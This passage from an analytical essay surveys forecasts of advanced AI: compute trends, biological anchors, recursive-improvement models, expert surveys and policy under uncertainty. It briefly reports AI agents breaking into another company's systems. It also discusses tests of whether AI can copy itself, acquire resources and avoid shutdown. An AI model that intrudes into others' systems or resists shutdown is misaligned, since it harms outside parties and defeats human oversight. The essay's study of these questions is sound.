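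Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how reliable a 25-year extension would be even if the measure were perfect. The series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with models from 2019, so $m$ is about 7. For $\tau = 25$, the accumulated shocks contribute 25 to the bracket and the misjudged drift contributes 89, so more than three quarters of the squared error would come from not knowing the average rate.

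### When the trends bend

The formula also assumes that the average rate never changes, but for AI the rate will have to change. Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, after about nine years a single run would cost more than $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output. At fourfold growth, this would take about eleven years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP.

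The projection depends heavily on when growth slows. If training compute grows fivefold a year until 2031 and then only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, it will be about 3 million times its 2026 level by 2051. If the fast growth lasts until 2035, the figure is 500 million, more than 150 times as large.

Forecasters can learn little from past data about when a growth curve will flatten. Many technologies follow a logistic curve, which starts as an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. When such a curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it first followed. METR's estimates can move by 50% when the tasks change, so nobody could detect a 10% gap in them. From the chart alone, a forecaster cannot tell whether the ceiling is ten times today's level or a billion times. Estimating the ceiling requires evidence from outside the trend data.

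### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for that reason in biology. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Its model has four main steps.

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does. Cotra relied on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, whose central figure was about $10^{15}$ calculations a second, with a plausible range from a hundredth of that to a hundred times as much.
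2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She used six "anchors" and gave each a weight.
3. Reduce that requirement over time as algorithms improve. She assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
4. Estimate how much computing a developer could buy each year. She assumed that a dollar's worth would double about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of American economic output.

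The anchors cover a huge range:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to adulthood, about $10^{24}$ calculations | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network comparable to the brain that learns from feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
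| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes of information | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about $10^{41}$ calculations | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that the requirement is no greater than what a developer can afford:

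$$P(\text{by year } t) = P\bigl(\text{requirement in year } t \le \text{spending}_t \times \text{calculations per dollar}_t\bigr)$$

Her median was 2052. More optimistic and more pessimistic assumptions moved it to about 2040 and 2090.

Anchors that differ by a factor of $10^{17}$ can give dates within a lifetime of one another because the model assumes exponential growth. Under Cotra's assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, effective computing doubles about 1.3 times a year, or grows tenfold about every two and a half years. A hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain therefore changes the date by only about five years, or eight once spending has stopped growing. The dates depend more on the growth rates than on the biology. If spending, hardware and algorithms all stalled, most of the anchors would stay out of reach.

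Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the method in 2021 for repeating Moravec's 1988 mistake. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines may differ from brains as much in how they use computing as in how they use power. The objection applies only partly to Cotra's model, which gives most of the weight to estimates of how artificial networks learn and uses the brain only to suggest how large a network to consider. But it still holds if the main obstacle is the lack of an idea that more computing cannot replace.

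Some of Cotra's inputs have since been tested. By 2023, developers had trained several systems with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, but no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution had followed. That rules out a literal reading of the lifetime anchor, although she had allowed for machines learning less efficiently than children. Her spending forecast was reasonably close, with the largest training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. She seems to have badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year or faster, so the computation required for a given result halves in under eight months. With yearly tripling, her model's wait for each factor of ten falls from about two and a half years to sixteen months.

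In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. Her revision illustrates how this kind of model can show which input was wrong and how far the date should move. But a model whose central date shifts by a decade in two years is poor support for a narrow range around 2051.

### When AI does the research

Cotra's algorithms improve at a steady pace, as if the people improving them stayed the same. If AI systems take over the research, each improvement may speed up the next. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much it gets from a given amount of computing. Two quantities determine whether its growth speeds up. One is $\lambda$, which describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it. It is usually below 1, because extra researchers duplicate work. The other is $\beta$, which describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does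 all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, the growth rate of $S$ is

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = k\,S^{\lambda - \beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Each doubling of $S$ then takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| $\lambda - \beta$ | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Position after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
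| +0.2 | 10 months | 3 months | Growth became infinite in under 8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 25 doublings, or 34 million times better |
| −0.2 | 14 months | 3.5 years | 11 doublings, or about 2,300 times better |

Infinite software is impossible, so the top row only shows that something outside the model would have to stop the growth. The same is true of much smaller advantages, because any advantage above about 0.06 makes growth run away before 2051.

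No one has measured these quantities precisely enough to choose a row. Researchers usually report the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 when growth speeds up. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it at roughly 0.8 for a leading chess program and 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, when they modelled the speed of such a feedback loop in 2025. These figures come from periods when people did the research, and it is difficult to measure how much effort went into it.

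Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the work. In their model, the feedback sustains an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They set $\lambda/\beta$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, and put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

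Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the staff exaggerated, but they also think the return is rising, so their calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a separate note for METR (2026).

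Even a real acceleration could be short-lived. Suppose that training a system has two stages, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and eliminating it reduces the total by half. After that, progress depends on the stage that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Experiments may be another bottleneck. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Faster thinking will not help much if researchers are waiting for available computers. Some algorithms also improve results only at a large scale, in which case better ideas cannot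 replace more hardware.

The closest look at the feedback so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

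In informal polls that METR examined, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a gain of about eleven times over the same 16 points would have been enough to sustain an acceleration. But the newest model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain would be spread over more than 16 points. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little thought, and the answers described individual productivity, not the company's overall speed.

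thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. The evidence does not reach that far. A pace that doubles once and then stays constant would fit fifty years of progress at the old rate into the years to 2051. That is a great deal, but it is a different future from one in which the pace keeps doubling. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months and said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

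### Forecasts that change what they predict

Every trend so far is the result of people's decisions, and forecasts influence those decisions. Moore's law is the best-known case. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers treated the forecast as a target, publishing shared roadmaps that set out what equipment and materials they would need, and when, to meet it. A company that made lenses for printing circuits could invest years ahead because it knew what its customers would be ready to buy, and companies expected to lose their markets if they fell behind.

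Moore's law took ever more work to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend continued because the industry kept spending more on it, so anyone extending such a trend is also forecasting that spending will keep rising.

AI depends even more on belief in its future. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A widely believed forecast that AI will soon do most work attracts money for data centres, and more data centres make the forecast more likely to come true. A loss of confidence would have the opposite effect, and could slow the growth in compute years before any physical limit did.

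A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. He made the appeal while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

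OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling, which would be too small to notice by 2051. Lasting obstacles matter more. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a treaty limiting training runs could flatten the trend for decades.

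Publishing the evidence behind a forecast can affect the outcome. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that explaining what had caused the acceleration would help competitors go faster too.

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to avoid it. Sarma and colleagues call it reflexivity and treat it as one of the problems in validating AI forecasts. It does not always make an accurate forecast impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who later made the failed forecast about machines doing any work, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction. Suppose HLMI by 2051 would have an 80% chance if nobody expected it, and that every 10 points in a published forecast $p$ alarm governments enough to lower the chance by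 5 points. Publishing 80% would reduce the chance to 40%. The forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

$$p = 0.8 - 0.5p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 53\%$$

To use this method, a forecaster has to know how people will react to a forecast, and nobody knows how governments will respond to forecasts of AI in the 2030s. Investors may react in the opposite direction. If they react strongly enough, a forecast of either 20% or 80% could prove correct, the first by discouraging investment and the second by attracting it. A forecaster who knew everything about the technology would still not know which to publish.

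## Why forecasts of AI around 2050 disagree

Lempert and colleagues call uncertainty deep when the parties to a decision cannot agree on models or probabilities. Published forecasts of advanced AI have central dates from 2028 to 2116, but this spread may not reflect deep uncertainty, because the forecasters may be answering different questions and might agree if they all answered the same one. Their disagreement would count as deep uncertainty only if it remained after they had answered the same question and seriously tried to resolve their differences.

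### The current forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives that survey's main figures.

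The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Metaculus runs two long-standing AGI questions. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its members' own forecasts.

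| Forecast | Target | Who answered, and when | Even chance by | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 738 researchers, summer 2022 | 2060 | 10% by 2029 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 1,714 of 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027, 80% by 2110 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 774 of the same 2,778 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 1,580 researchers in the survey, December 2024 | 2042 | — |
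| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | The same survey | 2098 | — |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI for non-physical work | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI for non-physical work | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 | — |
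| Metaculus | General AI, including a robotics test | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 | — |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, April 2026 | About 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | — |

The 2050 in the expert panel's row is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that, so on these figures the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. It would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

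### What the question asks for

Much of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts have different targets. An AI that can do all the coding at one company may still be unable to run a hospital, so a forecaster could expect the first by 2028 and something much broader by 2050. Deployment takes longer still. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only an even chance that such AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to.

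The 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour in the 2023 survey is harder to explain. The definitions differ mainly in that HLMI is about tasks and full automation is about occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI should have reached full automation or be close to it. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time employers need to adopt the machines, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

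Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the other question after answering several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and trying to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give later dates. Because different respondents answered the two questions, the gap does not necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but its size suggests that many had no settled view.

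Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the unprocessed answers from 2023. Respondents asked for years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median among those asked for probabilities was 30% for the same period.

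The form of the question makes a large difference to the forecast for 2051, which was 28 years away at the time of the survey. Linear interpolation between the median answers puts the chance of HLMI by 2051 at a little under 40% for respondents asked for probabilities and about 60% for those asked for years. A newspaper could therefore report that researchers expect HLMI by 2051 or that they don't, depending on which group's answers it used.

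Forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the survey answers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead would give absurd results, because a few people name dates hundreds of thousands of years away. Adamczewski prefers to use the median person's probability and combine the questions about tasks and occupations. His version of the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that using the median is an improvement. He is more confident about combining the questions, because he found that people quote the HLMI date, from the tasks question, far more often than the later date from the occupations question.

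### Who answers

In every survey from 2016 to 2023, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who earned it in North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in 30 years and the second in 74. Both groups publish at the same conferences, and no one has convincingly explained the 44-year gap.

Other differences between groups are smaller. The 2023 survey included researchers from four more conferences and journals, whose opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI only three years earlier than the experts did.

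People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. They predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the first results from the institute's panel. They know about systems that the public has not seen, but they also need investors to believe in rapid progress, and it is unclear how far to adjust their dates for either reason. According to Portfolio, researchers at these companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys because their employers now publish less at academic conferences. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey responded. If the rest hold different views, the median could be too early or too late.

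Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI doing its own research would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to show how large the difference is, or whether working at a company changes people's minds or attracts those who already expect fast progress.

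### Disagreement about AI itself

People give very different answers even when the question is worded the same way. The table shows the unprocessed probabilities of HLMI that researchers gave in the 2023 survey, excluding the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

| Period | Low answer (15th percentile) | Median | High answer (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
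| Within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Asking for a date in a different way shifted the estimate for 2051 by about 20 percentage points. The people in this table differ by 71 points for the 20-year horizon and by 85 for the 40-year horizon. Some of that difference may come from careless answering, since each person had only a few minutes for a question that deserves much longer. Adamczewski found that the answers for HLMI spread out fairly smoothly, whereas the probabilities people gave for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed large clusters near 0% and near 100%.

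The institute's panel was similarly divided on narrower questions. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve at least one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. The most optimistic quarter also forecast that AI discoveries would account for 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter forecast 10%. Differing definitions of AGI cannot explain these gaps, because neither question mentions AGI.

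The main dispute is over whether present methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) considered it plausible that by 2030 developers would have AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They saw no fundamental obstacle that would stop present methods at the human level. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, just over 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought present methods were sufficient and 26% thought they might be, according to Playtech's Romanian press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

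Some researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough still expect it soon. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have held both this view and the view that a breakthrough is needed. People can therefore agree on how AGI will be achieved but disagree on when, or the reverse.

Forecasters also disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research, which the growth models discussed earlier are meant to estimate. When asked whether this could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave a median answer of "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. The Astral Codex Ten blogger calls this question one of the biggest gaps in his view and doubts that anyone else knows the answer. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do most knowledge work by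 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, so one person's uncertainty can cover much of the range of different experts' forecasts.

### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

People can disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, discussion should bring opinions closer together.

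Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read arguments from both sides, debated them, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They also forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

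Over two months, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

Near-term events looked unlikely to settle the disagreement. Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the one expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants still expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap. Sceptics said a real demonstration of these abilities would move them more than theory had. The worried group would be reassured by years of progress without one.

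The two groups gave similar answers to some questions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in human wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The groups mostly disagreed about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

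The sceptics doubted that cognitive ability could transform the world without strong physical abilities, and some expected a long tail of jobs that would still need people. They also treated extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, while the worried group thought that building something more intelligent than people was obviously dangerous.

This disagreement about the consequences of AI is the lasting kind that Lempert and colleagues had in mind. It is weaker evidence of lasting disagreement about capability. The organisers chose people because they disagreed about catastrophe, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much typical experts disagree, and 22 people is a small sample. No one has run a comparable exercise on whether HLMI will exist by 2051. The 2023 survey suggests that participants would start with a wide range of answers, but discussion might narrow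 that range more than it narrowed the range of opinions about extinction.

### Why the dates keep moving

The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Whether the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys makes the forecasts too unstable to be useful depends on how a sensible forecast should change over time.

A coherent forecaster cannot expect her probability to move in a known direction. Suppose next year will bring either strong results, with probability $q$, or weak ones. Her probability today has to equal the average of the two she might hold afterwards:

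$$P_{\text{today}} = q \times P_{\text{after strong results}} + (1-q) \times P_{\text{after weak results}}$$

If a forecaster would move to 60% after strong results and to 40% after weak ones, and both are equally likely, she should be at 50% now. If she expects to be at 60% whatever happens, she should move to 60% now, because she already has the reason for it. If she stayed at 50%, she would be willing to sell a bet today for 0.50 that she expects to buy back for 0.60.

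Median dates, however, tend to move later while nothing happens, as with the forecaster described earlier who says "twenty years" every year. So a median that moves earlier means forecasters have seen something they did not expect.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 in that period, and a large shift can be a reasonable response to such evidence. The shift in years also makes the change look larger than it was. Interpolation between the published points shows that the forecast chance of HLMI by 2051 rose from about 40% to about 52%. Because this probability rises slowly with each year around the middle of the century, a difference of 12 percentage points can move the median by more than a decade.

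The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how much movement to expect. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability $p_0$ and eventually learns the answer, her squared changes along the way should on average add up to

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\Bigr] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

A coherent forecaster who starts at 40% should expect the squared changes in her probability to add up to 0.24 by the time she reaches 0% or 100%. A change of 12 points adds 0.0144, or 6% of that total, so one such change is well within what she should expect. But a change of that size every year for 25 years would add up to 0.36, which would suggest that forecasters were overreacting to the news.

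Repeated changes in one direction give more reason to doubt the forecasts than one large change does. Dates for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in each new survey, but the first move was only a year, and three moves are too few to establish a pattern. Other dates moved both ways, such as the median for full automation of labour, which went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 and 2098. AI Impacts also asked about 18 specific abilities in 2016, and 15 of those forecasts had moved to later dates by the subsequent surveys.

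Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for AGI fell from 50 years away to five by 2025. Since then, the date for Metaculus's stricter question has moved about two years later. The AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated coding about three years later during 2025, then about a year and a half earlier in early 2026. Forecasters would be expected to revise their dates in both directions whether they were responding to evidence or following the latest headlines.

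Surveys can also shift without many people changing their minds, because each one asks a different group. The institute's panel avoids this by asking the same people again. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at 9. About three quarters ended within one point of their first answer. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Opinions had moved towards greater impact, but much less dramatically than the dates forecast in the surveys.

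### Short-range forecasts and their results

Repeated errors in the same direction would be a more direct sign of bias, and there is some evidence of this for AI. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best system scored about 50%.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 2.3% among superforecasters and 8.6% among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

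In the latest and milder example, the institute's panel was asked in spring 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. While the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the progress expected for the year had happened by May.

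These results justify moving forecast dates only modestly earlier across the board. They all concern abilities that are easy to test, and they are not independent, because the same advances in language models caused most of the surprises. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in Olympiad mathematics could still be right about its progress in surgery. The tournament's organisers also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so the results do not show which side of that dispute is right.

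Superforecasters' errors in predicting AI test results weaken the case for trusting forecasters because of their track record on other subjects. They earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies, where assuming that little will change is often a good start, but that assumption served them badly for AI. On the panel's 2026 questions, they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, so they may have learned from those errors.

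### When some people say AGI has arrived

By September 2026, people also disagreed about whether AGI already existed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that it was AGI. In the Cybernews poll a month later, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed and 4% said nobody could ever build it. The poll had defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A system that solves research mathematics but loses track of a long office task meets that definition only if "wide range" is read generously.

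A forecast of when AGI will arrive combines a prediction about future systems with a judgment about whether today's systems already qualify. Suppose 22% of a panel think AGI already exists and so give it a 100% chance by 2051, while the rest give it 50% on average. The panel's average is then 61%. The extra 11 points come entirely from disagreement over what counts as AGI, and a planner would be mistaken to treat them as information about the next 25 years.

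The institute tries to settle such disputes in advance by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Relying on the panel's judgment gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters must then predict what experts will say. An expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to agree should therefore give a later date than when she expects AGI to arrive.

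Even the Forecasting Research Institute's own staff have confused the expected share of a panel with the probability of an outcome. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that exactly 23 of 100 panellists would choose that scenario would also have answered 23%, however likely she thought the scenario was.

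HLMI avoids the problem for now, because it includes physical work and so has clearly not been reached. But it may come long after the changes that matter to a government, since AI could take over most office work while plumbers are still cheaper than robots.

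## Choosing policies without a trusted forecast

Suppose a minister has to decide in late 2026 how much to prepare for far more capable AI. One adviser says nobody can give a probability for HLMI by 2051, another puts it at 40%, and a third will only give a range of 20% to 80%. Their disagreement matters to her only if it changes what she should do. If the same policy is best at 20%, 40% and 80%, she can adopt it without deciding which adviser is right.

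### Robust decision making

Most policy analysis starts by estimating how likely each future is, then picks the option with the best expected result. Policy analysts call this "predict-then-act". Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with the options instead:

1. Propose a strategy, usually the existing plan.
2. Use a computer model to work out its results in a large number of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
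3. Pick out the futures in which the strategy fails and find what they have in common.
4. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, then test it again.

The cycle ends when the people responsible can accept the remaining weaknesses. An analyst using robust decision making sorts thousands of simulations into successes and failures, then looks for a way to avoid the failures without major drawbacks. A predict-then-act analyst might run the same simulations but would weight them by likelihood and report an average.

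Robert Lempert and David Groves (2010) applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles that served about 800,000 people. In 2005 the agency had adopted a long-term plan to recycle more water and store more underground. Climate models disagreed about whether the region would become wetter or drier. Lempert and Groves simulated the plan in hundreds of futures and found that it became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater.

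They then changed the plan so the agency would monitor supply and demand and invest more if it saw a shortage coming. This eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A version that also called for early expansion of groundwater storage and recycling eliminated more than 80%. The agency could see that this version was better without deciding which climate model to believe.

Those percentages are shares of the simulated futures, so they don't mean that the risk of high costs fell by 80%. The study also relied on a good model of how rain, pipes and groundwater behave. Researchers have no comparable model of how AI affects a society, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to estimate many of the results by judgement.

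### Three policies for AI

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the method can do. The minister is considering three policies. "Assume slow" spends almost nothing on preparation. "Assume fast" spends heavily now on retraining, safety testing and unemployment benefits. "Staged, with triggers" makes cheap preparations now and expands them if certain signs of rapid progress appear.

The table shows each policy's payoff in three futures, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future.

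| Policy | AI stalls | Gradual progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume slow | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | −20 (28) | 28 |
| Assume fast | 2 (8) | 5 (2) | 8 (0) | 8 |
| Staged, with triggers | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 3 (5) | 5 |

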